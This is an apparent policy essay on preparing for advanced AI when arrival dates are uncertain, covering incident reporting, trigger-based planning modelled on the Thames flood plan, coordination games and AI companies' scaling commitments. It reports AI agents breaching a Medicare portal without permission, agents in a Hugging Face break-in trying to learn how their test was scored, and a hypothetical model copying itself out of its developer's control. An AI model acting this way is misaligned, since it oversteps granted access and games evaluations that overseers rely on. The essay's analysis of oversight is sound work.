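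Both lists include government expertise, research into what AI can do, early warning and international cooperation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and thank Narayanan for feedback. But they also thank Kokotajlo, who expects a very different future. The lists differ on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which RAND's robust policies omit.

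Two other RAND papers look for similar measures. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six model strategies and proposes several no-regret steps as the foundations of a national one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should try to avoid disaster however AGI develops, without aiming to win the race or slow it down. Its measures include ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military power. A rival government might regret those measures, so a no-regret step for one country doesn't necessarily belong in an international agreement.

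### Where a measure acts on the way to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm through five stages: a company develops an ability, the ability spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Most efforts to deal with advanced AI act on the first two stages, by changing what companies build or who can get it. Adaptation acts on the last three and assumes that AI will spread.

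In their example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, breaks into its computers and sells secrets to a foreign state. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. For defence, it can train employees to spot fake emails and let very few of them open secret files. It can also keep false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer, which is a form of remedy.

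Measures that act later in this chain usually need fewer correct predictions. For example, hiding contact details does nothing against a dishonest employee, but false documents may mislead the buyer however the thief got in. Later measures also let more of the harm happen first, so a company that is unsure how an attack will come has reason to pay for both early and late measures.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. If the cycle moves faster than the hazard, a mistaken prediction can be corrected in the next round. But society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known, and a sudden loss of jobs could destabilise a country so badly that later help would come too late.

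### How the main measures cope with wrong predictions

Incident reporting stays useful when predictions fail because it deals with events that have already happened. If a law requires companies to report every case in which their AI system enters a computer without permission, nobody has to predict why the system would do so. But reporting can't prevent a catastrophe that is the first incident of its kind, and it fails if nobody notices that AI was involved. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI often contributes to harm much less directly than cigarettes contribute to disease. Voluntary records also have gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database contains only incidents reported in the news.

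Independent testers who examine every new model can find a dangerous ability even if forecasts got its timing wrong, but they may miss one they didn't think to test for. They also need access to models before release. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the UK's AI Safety Institute hadn't received such access to the most advanced models in 2024, and one reported reason was the difficulty of coordinating with institutes in several countries.

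Technical staff in government are useful after a surprise because managers can reassign them. A specialist hired to study AI-written viruses can switch to studying AI agents that delete hospital records. A government that waits for the surprise before hiring may find that the specialists work elsewhere. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the US government is trying to catch up.

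Whistleblower protection draws on knowledge that outsiders lack. An employee can report something alarming even if it is on nobody's list of hazards, and the law imposes little burden in years when there is nothing to report. But it depends on an employee seeing and recognising the problem, and AI agents that work overnight may do so with nobody watching.

Defences in cybersecurity and biosecurity protect the target, so they often work against several kinds of attacker. Once a bank has fixed a flaw in its software, neither a criminal nor an AI agent can exploit it. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to dangerous biological materials and equipment works against terrorists whether they learned their methods from AI or from the internet. These defences are already useful, so they wouldn't be wasted if an AI hazard arrived later than predicted. They don't help against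 other kinds of harm, such as mass unemployment.

Encouraging defenders to use AI deserves more suspicion than the other entries in the "any future" groups. An AI system that protects a hospital network may need broad access to it, and if the system misbehaves, it could use that access to cause harm. The measure is safer if the system can only find flaws and suggest fixes, while a person decides what to change.

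### Three measures tested in 2026

An OpenAI model breached a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI told the government agency Services Australia 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the model did open non-public files. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious about the delay.

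The breach supports a reporting duty, but only as an example of what happens when a report comes late. Nobody knows what an earlier report would have prevented, and the direct harm seems to have been small. But OpenAI did not warn the agency for twelve weeks, so the agency had less reason to check whether anyone else had got in the same way. A duty to report within days would have applied even if no official had imagined such a break-in. Someone competent would also have to receive the reports. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says that emails and texts reveal delays and worries in Canberra.

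Independent investigation had a better result that summer. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face break-in in August, the month after it happened. It concluded that the agents were trying to learn how their test was scored more than they were trying to get the answers. This matters for prevention because a company that suspected simple theft might have locked up the answers and paid less attention to how the agents coordinated or what the scoring encouraged them to do. But METR could only infer the motive, and such investigations depend on the records a company keeps and shares. They also begin after the damage, so they mainly help prevent the next incident.

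The third test concerned early access for defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, but gave selected organisations access to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with extra safeguards, so those organisations had a head start of roughly two months.

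By November, only about 4% of the AI-found flaws counted in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed, because the software's maintainers still have to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it. This suggests that the next pound spent on defence should go to maintainers before more searching, though the count doesn't show whether attackers found any of the remaining flaws.

In June, an outside review by Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in discovering them was unclear. Attackers probably benefit more than defenders from skill at exploiting flaws, though defenders can use it to show that a flaw is serious. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. That may still be true, but only for defenders who can install the fixes.

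### Restricting powerful models or spreading them

People who agree on all these measures may still disagree about who should have access to powerful AI. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means that governments limit how many people and organisations can obtain it. They can restrict exports of computer chips, require developers to have licences or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

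The case for restriction is that governments can watch a handful of developers but not thousands. Even Narayanan and Kapoor say nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI is a superintelligence. Openly released models have also already done harm. Bernardi and colleagues mention fake intimate images of real people and sexual images of children, and note that small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

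Narayanan and Kapoor reply that restriction is hard to enforce and creates dangers of its own. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more people. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

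If restriction succeeded, many businesses would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could expose all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when worms spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study safety. If a restricted model leaked, a country that had relied on the restriction would have few other defences. Meta's first Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers.

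| Policy | If AI develops like earlier technologies | If a few systems become far more capable than people |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Less competition, fewer outside researchers, and flaws shared by many users | Governments have fewer developers to watch, but a leak could undo the policy |
| Spread access | More defenders and more competition | Many people control dangerous systems, and nobody can recall them |

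The incidents of 2026 support arguments on both sides. The agents in the Medicare and Hugging Face cases belonged to OpenAI, so limits on public access would not have stopped them. A government that restricts AI to a few companies still has to inspect those companies. But investigators could trace the agents to one company, which would be harder if thousands of people ran similar systems. Agents that act together without permission also make the right-hand column of the table more relevant than it seemed in 2025.

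Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to stay ready to change course fits some measures better than others. A government can merge two regulators or end a subsidy, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. An agreement could therefore treat open release separately from the rest of their fourth group and require stronger evidence before each irreversible step. However, defenders and researchers can't use the model while its release is delayed.

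Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, a compromise in which a company first gives a new model to a small group and then widens access gradually, so that others have time to prepare. They also want defenders to have stronger models than attackers can easily get. This approach works only while the best models stay ahead of the widely available ones and defenders use that time to make repairs. Project Glasswing gave defenders time, but they hadn't made most of the repairs by November.

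### Planning for early or late arrival

A restriction that helps in the short run can backfire later. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gives the example of American export controls on chips, which may slow China down if transformative AI arrives soon. But if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it get ahead.

Ord uses "transformative AI" loosely, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to 100 years away. He thinks nearly everyone should have a similarly broad range, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow one, and many of them have wide ranges too. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, gave an 80%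 interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Ord draws two conclusions for planning. Society should prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because early arrival would find people least prepared. But some people should also work on projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students. Ord had hesitated to write another book because it would take about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had:

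expected value = value if finished in time × (1 − probability that AI arrives first)

Whether the book is the better choice depends heavily on how likely AI is to make it useless. If AI able to automate all white-collar work would do so, then under the AI Futures Project's November forecast for that milestone, the book would keep at most 35–65% of its expected value, and less after adding the chance that such AI arrives between 2028 and the book's fifth year. A book worth three times as much as the author's best short project before this discount might still be the better choice, but one worth only slightly more would not be.

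People who want to give early arrival extra weight also argue that fewer people would have time to help, so each person's work would matter more. They add that planners know more about the next two years than about the 2040s, and that planners can switch to slower projects if nothing happens but can't go back and prepare for an early arrival. This last argument works for many measures, such as a public information campaign, which a government can postpone. But some slow projects, such as training experienced inspectors, must start now to be ready in time.

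Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to weigh these considerations in a research note that its authors call rough. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and asks how much good the same effort would do in each. For efforts to stop AI from taking control from people, it calculates:

impact = reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of the future without a takeover

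The note estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date. If a researcher could reduce the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points to do more good. According to the note, this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. It also suggests that donors may do more good in the 2035 case, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. The researcher would still have to multiply each impact by the probability of that date, a step the note does not include.

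Negotiators would struggle to use these figures. The 2027 estimate is lower mainly because a few people might seize extreme power, which most governments would probably call a bad outcome. The 2045 estimate is lower mainly because the authors expect authoritarian countries such as China to have more influence by then, and China is unlikely to sign an agreement based on that judgement. The parties could still use the note's conclusion that different people should prepare for different dates.

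Sarma and colleagues divide the work by field instead. They want security measures based on the earlier of the plausible dates, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building test facilities too soon. But they warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution, since every extra safeguard might help prevent some catastrophe. The warning applies especially to strict rules, which burden developers every year until the hazard arrives, and less to a team of testers, who will probably do useful work in the meantime.

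### What else could the money buy?

By the usual definition, a no-regret measure is better than doing nothing in every future, but it may not be the best use of limited money. Suppose a health ministry can spend £10 million on a team to test AI systems, and the team would prevent at least £12 million of harm in every future. The team is a no-regret measure. But if spending the same £10 million on replacing the hospitals' oldest computers would prevent £30 million of harm in every future, the ministry should replace the computers first, and fund the team as well if it can afford both.

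Narayanan and Kapoor don't give costs for the measures they list, and some would be hard to estimate. Protecting the free press, for example, could mean a small grant or a permanent subsidy. Sarma and colleagues describe other drawbacks that are easy to overlook. Large companies can absorb the expense of new rules more easily than start-ups can, and nobody can count the inventions that people never attempted because of a rule. Even a reporting duty can become expensive if it covers every trivial error.

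Opportunity cost can also be a reason to choose resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have long spent far too little on preventing pandemics, and they object to treating such old dangers as AI risks that need AI-specific solutions. Better disease surveillance would help against natural outbreaks as well as AI-assisted bioterrorism. A ministry comparing surveillance with a narrow AI safeguard should count both benefits.

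Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes an economic case for resilience. A country or company ultimately gains the benefit of using AI minus the cost of its accidents, though most treat AI as a race to the most advanced system. A country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could overtake one that adopted it earlier. Jackson expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI, because complex systems fail in ways their designers can't foresee. He cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

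In all four of Jackson's hypothetical futures, AI brings large benefits, but the amount of damage varies. Resilience mostly protects profits when damage is limited, but it may determine whether a company or even a state survives when accidents spread through power grids and supply chains. That is a good reason to buy some resilience, but it doesn't settle how much to buy. A company that spends heavily on backups and then has few accidents will have less money for everything else than its rivals do.

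The objection therefore applies more to some measures than others. Whistleblower protection needs little money, so it takes little away from other work. Technical experts are scarce, and a ministry that hires ten of them to monitor AI companies may be taking them from work on hospital security. Before the parties call a measure no-regret, each could name the best alternative it would have to give up. The Australian government might name a cheaper alternative to a new reporting office, such as adding AI incidents to the cyberattack reports it already receives.

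## Setting triggers for action when dates are unknown

Some protections cost too much to buy now but take too long to build once the danger is near. A backup computer network for every hospital in a country might take almost two years to install, and the health ministry would waste its money if AI agents never became good at breaking into hospitals. The ministry can choose a trigger rather than a start year, because the forecasts behind that year might soon change. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts an action or a review. If the condition is met sooner than expected, the ministry starts building sooner, and if it is never met, the ministry doesn't spend the money.

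A trigger needs six parts. The example in the table is invented.

| Part | Example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Average number of computers that the best AI agent takes over, without help, in a test copy of a hospital network | Each party watches something different |
| Level | 5.7 computers | The parties argue about whether the time has come |
| Measurer | A public testing institute, every month | Nobody looks, or only the agent's developer does |
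| Action | Build the backup network | Officials start discussing their options when they should be building |
| Responsible party | The health ministry, with money set aside | Everyone waits for somebody else |
| Lead time | 18 months, after three months to reach a decision | The network arrives too late |

It is easy to propose an indicator and a level for a trigger without settling how to measure the indicator. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they do more than half of AI research. Only the AI companies can see how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to measure this in a standard way, but expect each to hesitate because rivals or regulators might use the figure against it. They also warn that leading benchmarks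 often saturate within two years of release. A trigger based on a saturated test no longer works, because the score can't rise any further.

### London's plan for an unknown sea level

The best-known example of planning with triggers is Thames Estuary 2100, a plan published in 2012 for protecting London from the sea. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes when a storm or a very high tide would send water over the walls upstream. Its designers expected it to give the intended protection until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, began work on the plan to decide what should follow.

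Any new barrier would cost billions and last for decades, so a wrong guess about sea level would be expensive. But nobody could give reliable probabilities for the water level in 2100, partly because the models handled ice sheets and storm tracks badly. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes how the planners started with the defences instead and worked out how far extreme water levels would have to rise before each one failed. Scientists thought a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 most likely, and the planners also tested their ideas against a deliberately pessimistic rise of 4.2 metres.

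Improving the existing barrier would be enough for a rise in water level of up to about 2.3 metres. In the worst case, London would need a barrage, which closes off the river permanently. Other options included a new barrier downstream and marshes that store flood water. With a rise of about five metres, protecting London in its current form would become difficult, and people might have to leave some areas.

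For each option, the planners then wrote down the water level at which London would need it and the time it would take to build. They counted back from that level to set a decision point. *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), a fact sheet about the plan, lists the levels. Heights are in metres above the baseline that British maps use for sea level, and a "1-in-1,000" water level has a 0.1% chance each year.

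| Work | Must be finished before |
|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | The 1-in-1,000 water level at Southend, near the sea, exceeds 5.24 metres |
| Raise the walls upstream | The barrier closes 50 times a year on average |
| Improve or replace the barrier | The 1-in-1,000 water level at the barrier exceeds 6.5 metres |

Dutch water researchers later developed this way of planning into Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. A pathway is a sequence of measures, and planners switch to the next measure before the current one stops working. In London, all the pathways begin with maintaining the defences and raising the walls, which also makes the barrier last longer. The agency could therefore put off choosing between barriers until about 2050, when it would have forty more years of measurements.

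While the planners were still working on the plan, new modelling cut the worst case from 4.2 metres to 2.7, and the near-term advice stayed the same. This was a fairly easy test of the plan, since a lower worst case rarely makes early precautions look inadequate. But according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the walls will need to reach the same heights even if the deadlines move.

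The planners used the most likely rate of rise to compare costs and to estimate when each decision would fall due. Reeder, who worked for the agency, and Ranger call the method "scenario neutral" because nobody has to say how likely each future is, but this slightly overstates its independence from forecasts. The planners could correct the timetable later, and they avoided relying on the forecast for anything they couldn't undo.

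Waiting also costs money. The agency has to repair old structures to make them last, and it needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, in an area where land is in very high demand. A government that keeps several AI policies open would similarly have to pay for staff and draft legislation that it may never use.

### What the ten-year review changed

The Environment Agency checks the indicators for its Thames Estuary 2100 plan every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update came out in 2023, and the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes.

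| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finish raising the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time needed to plan that work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Finish raising the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Options still open | All, with two favoured | All, with costs and benefits now much closer |

The sea rose by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016). *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the measured rise gave no reason to change the 2070 date, but that more frequent closures of the barrier suggested raising the upstream walls sooner. The agency also brought the barrier decision forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval. Most of the new dates therefore came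 from watching a second indicator, barrier closures, and from more realistic estimates of planning and approval times. A committee on AI hazards could easily make the same mistake if it debates AI forecasts but accepts the first estimate of how long a safeguard takes to build.

The number of closures is a useful indicator because the barrier becomes unreliable if staff can't maintain it between closures. But the count combines closures for river floods and for tides. Carbon Brief (2014) reported that of the 43 closures between the start of the 2013/14 season and 18 February, 38 were for river floods after heavy rain and only five were for tides. The agency also decides when to close the gates, and it plans to stop closing them for smaller river floods, which will lower the count even if the sea keeps rising. Anyone using such an indicator should publish a separate count for each cause and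 say when the counting rules change. The same applies to a count of AI incidents, which could fall because a company narrowed its definition of an incident.

The plan may already need another correction. In August, The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it was closing more often than anticipated. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build, so one needed by 2060 might have to be under way by 2030, ten years before the agency is due to choose, and work on one needed by 2050 should have started in 2020. The agency hasn't changed its official dates, and 30 years is the upper estimate. But if the officials are right, the decision point is too late, even though the rule for calculating it was sound.

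The agency also found that its partners didn't know who was supposed to do what. It has since named a party for each task. For instance, councils have until 2030 to work out with residents how their riversides should look, and the owners of the downstream walls have until 2040 to raise or replace them.

### Counting back from the danger point

The sea rises by millimetres a year, which gives planners decades to notice a mistake. AI indicators can double within months, so the same arithmetic leaves much less room for error. In the hospital example, suppose that an AI agent could shut down a whole hospital once it can take over 64 computers, and that the indicator doubles every six months. The ministry needs three months to reach a decision, six to design the backup network and get it approved, and 12 to build it, so it needs 21 months' notice in all. The trigger level follows from this formula:

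trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(notice needed ÷ doubling time)

The indicator doubles every six months, so it grows by a factor of about 11.3 in 21 months. That puts it at about 5.7 computers 21 months before it reaches the dangerous number, 64. A ministry that waited until the agent could take over 32 computers would have only six months left.

If progress speeds up and the indicator doubles every four months, the 3.5 doublings from 5.7 to 64 would take only 14 months. The network would then be finished seven months after the danger began. The ministry never named a date, but it assumed a growth rate, and its mistake about that rate made the network late. The ministry has three remedies.

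| Remedy | Result if the indicator doubles every four months | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the trigger from 5.7 to 1.7 | The full 21 months' notice | If the pace stays at six months, the ministry starts 10.5 months sooner than it needs to |
| Decide and design in advance, leaving only the 12 months of building | 14 months' notice is enough, with two to spare | The design work is wasted if the hazard never comes |
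| Add a second trigger that starts the work if growth speeds up | 17 months' notice, if the change begins when the indicator is at 2 and testers take three months to notice it | Still four months short, and uneven data can cause false alarms |

Testers need those three months because a change in growth is hard to see at first. In one month the indicator rises by 12% at the old pace and 19% at the new one, and a few unusual test runs could account for the difference. After three months the increases are 41% and 68%, which are easier to tell apart. The ministry would do best to combine the growth trigger with advance design, which would give it 17 months to do 12 months of work.

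Infrequent testing also shortens the warning time. If the institute tested only once a year, the indicator could pass 5.7 the day after a test, and nobody would know until it had reached about 23, with nine months left at the old pace. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

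An error in the danger level does less damage than an error in the growth rate. If an agent can shut down a hospital with 32 computers instead of 64, the ministry loses one doubling, or six months. Two experts who disagree by a factor of two about where the danger begins could therefore accept the lower figure, and at worst the network would be ready six months early. But if growth is faster than estimated, every doubling between the trigger and the danger takes less time than planned.

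This arithmetic doesn't help if the prediction was wrong about the kind of hazard. If the hospitals fail because an AI agent already inside their network deletes the records, the number of computers an outside agent can take over is irrelevant. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that triggers should also use measures of AI's effects on society. One such trigger might be three hospital outages in a year that involve AI in any way. It would respond to causes nobody had listed, but only after some patients had suffered. It therefore suits quick actions, such as taking AI agents off hospital networks, better than a building project of almost two years.

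### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A trigger set at a disputed danger level can also make it harder for several parties to act together. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a version of this problem in experiments on climate cooperation. In games of this type, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared fund, and if the total falls short of a threshold, everyone suffers a simulated catastrophe. Groups cooperated when they knew the threshold and largely failed to when it was uncertain. Mengesha's summary of the evidence is that contributions collapse even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to each player becoming less sure of what the others will do, which makes paying look more like a waste.

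A simple invented game gives another reason. Ten countries can prevent a disaster that would cost each of them £20 million, and they all know that prevention costs £100 million in total. If nine have paid £10 million each, the tenth can avoid losing £20 million by paying the last £10 million, so it would be foolish to refuse.

Now suppose the total needed could be anything between £50 million and £150 million, with every amount equally likely. Within that range, each extra £1 million lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth £200,000 to the country that pays and £2 million to the ten countries together. Each country gains by leaving the payment to the others, so selfish countries would pay nothing, although all of them would be better off paying £15 million each and removing the danger.

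If research narrowed the range to between £95 million and £105 million, an extra million paid within that range would lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which would be worth £2 million to the country that paid it. In this game, a selfish country gains by paying when the range is less than £20 million wide and the others have already paid enough to reach it. Research that narrows a dispute can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't end it.

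Governments may do better than the laboratory volunteers did, because governments have inspectors and treaties. But if an AI agreement depends on one contested line, such as the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, every signatory has a similar excuse. A company can say that the real danger lies beyond that line and that its restraint would make little difference.

Negotiators can attach a guaranteed penalty to an agreed line even when they don't know where the danger begins. If every country that paid less than £15 million lost trade worth £16 million, paying would be cheaper wherever the danger began. The penalty works only if the other countries are willing to impose it, and they lose trade too when they do. Parties can also split one large action into steps, each triggered at a different level of the indicator. The health ministry could design its backup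 network when the indicator reaches 2 and build it at 5.7. Someone who doubts that 5.7 is close to the danger may still accept a few months of design work.

### Filing planned responses in advance

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would let parties coordinate without a shared threshold for action. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for each crisis, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Parties that disagree about how likely a crisis is could still tell one another how they would respond.

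Suppose the scenario is an AI agent spreading through hospital computers. The hospitals plan to move their records to a cloud provider, while the provider plans to suspend every account that the agent might have reached. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but together they would leave doctors without records. If both plans were in the registry, its staff could spot the conflict and ask the two sides to resolve it in advance.

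The registry could also cover cases that fall between the categories in AI companies' safety frameworks. Mengesha mentions a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Nobody would know how dangerous it was, and the people in charge might be discussing it for the first time. Other fields have arrangements for such confusion. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share standard terms for classifying accidents.

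Companies have reason to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. Mengesha would therefore reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if their trigger was met and they failed to act.

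The bond could backfire, because a company that loses money by ignoring its trigger has a motive to choose one that will almost never be met. The panel would therefore have to judge the trigger as well as the company's response to it. Filing would also be expensive, and a badly chosen trigger can cause so many false alarms that nobody takes it seriously. The registry is still only a proposal. Mengesha thinks transparency without legal commitments may be enough to improve coordination a good deal. The authority could test this cheaply with drills before asking anyone for a bond.

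Even without bonds, the registry would reduce one cause of the failures in the threshold games, which was uncertainty about what other players intended. It wouldn't remove the temptation to let others pay.

### Limiting the speed of growth

A regulator could also limit how fast a company expands its use of a technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this with a mathematical model in which people learn about a technology by using it more and by waiting. Using it more can reveal a danger too late to reverse course, while waiting delays the benefits.

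Suppose a company wants to put AI agents into 1,000 hospitals. The regulator asks what it would do if it ran the project itself with the information it has. It might start with ten hospitals, move to 100 after a year without serious problems, and stop at ten if problems appeared. The regulator then makes those numbers the company's cap and revises it as it learns more. The company can expand more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit.

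In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know what else the company knows. The regulator also doesn't know exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's. It knows only that the company is more willing to take risks, because the company bears less of the harm or gets more of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any tax, gives society a better guaranteed result across all these possibilities.

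If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than the path it would have chosen itself, so no policy can guarantee society a better outcome. The rest of the proof shows that society always does at least this well under the cap. A company with more information that stays below its limit is usually waiting to see whether bad news arrives before it takes a step it can't reverse. Since the company is less cautious than society, a delay that is worthwhile for the company is worthwhile for society too.

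Companies may not believe a rule that the regulator will later want to change, and may adjust their behaviour to influence the change. A further theorem shows that if the technology can have only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator will never have a reason to abandon. This could be an advantage in AI policy, where governments change often and can't bind their successors.

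The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, however. The theorem assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that nobody can reduce its use once it has grown. The second assumption fits a downloaded model better than a service its owner can switch off. The theorem also assumes a single company, so it doesn't cover a race in which a rival abroad ignores the limit. Finally, it assumes that the company and the regulator start with the same probability that the technology is dangerous. "Worst case" therefore covers what the company might know or want, but not the possibility that the regulator is wrong about the hazard. Under deep uncertainty, the parties would first have to agree on the probabilities used to calculate the cap, and they might argue about those as much as about dates.

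A cruder speed limit could still make triggers more reliable. The hospital trigger of 5.7 gives enough notice only if the indicator takes at least six months to double. If a limit kept the indicator from doubling faster than that, the ministry would have its 21 months' notice without lowering the trigger. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases where people can make a technology safer over time, and the adaptive limit is still the best policy in those cases.

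Choosing what to limit is difficult. A regulator can count the hospitals that use an agent, or measure the computing power used to train it, which some laws already use as a threshold. But developers find ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so the number of computers an agent can take over might double in four months while the regulated quantity stayed within its cap. The testing institute would have to keep measuring what the agents can do, and the regulator would have to tighten the cap when ability grew faster than the regulated quantity.

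## What happened when AI companies committed to triggers

AI companies have been setting triggers for themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety policy built on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it to a wider audience in 2024. Under such a commitment, a company delays a model if the safeguards aren't ready before the model reaches a dangerous capability, which Karnofsky called a "tripwire". One of his examples was the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model that could do this would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get such help. Another candidate was the ability to do the work of a leading company's AI research team at a similar cost.

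Chris Painter of METR has argued that these commitments let people who disagree about the speed of AI progress agree on what to do. Someone who expects a dangerous model next year wants the safeguards soon, and someone who expects none for thirty years can sign too, because the promise requires very little until then. But both assume that everyone will recognise the dangerous model when it arrives, and recognising it turned out to be the hard part for Anthropic.

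### The first two years

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, it needed level 3 safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse or steal. Anthropic described level 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such advanced models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

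The promise had an exception that many people overlooked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how that exception widened. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

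In May 2025 Anthropic put level 3 into effect because it could no longer make a good case that its models were unable to help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that they could. The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Putting the safeguards in place took work from many departments with other priorities, and Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, believes the company would not have managed it without something like the policy. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

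That same month, Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. A critic could fairly be suspicious of the timing. Anthropic argued that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would more likely do so through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through a stolen copy.

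### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) assessed its own policy when it released version 3.0 in February. It counted the level 3 safeguards and the policy's influence on others as successes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish such documents.

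Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. When a model crossed one, the company planned to add safeguards and then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. The plan mostly failed because models came close to the thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them.

Biology is the clearest case. Anthropic's models now pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can't argue that the risk is low. But a model that answers questions about viruses correctly may be little help to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying, so the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and by the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

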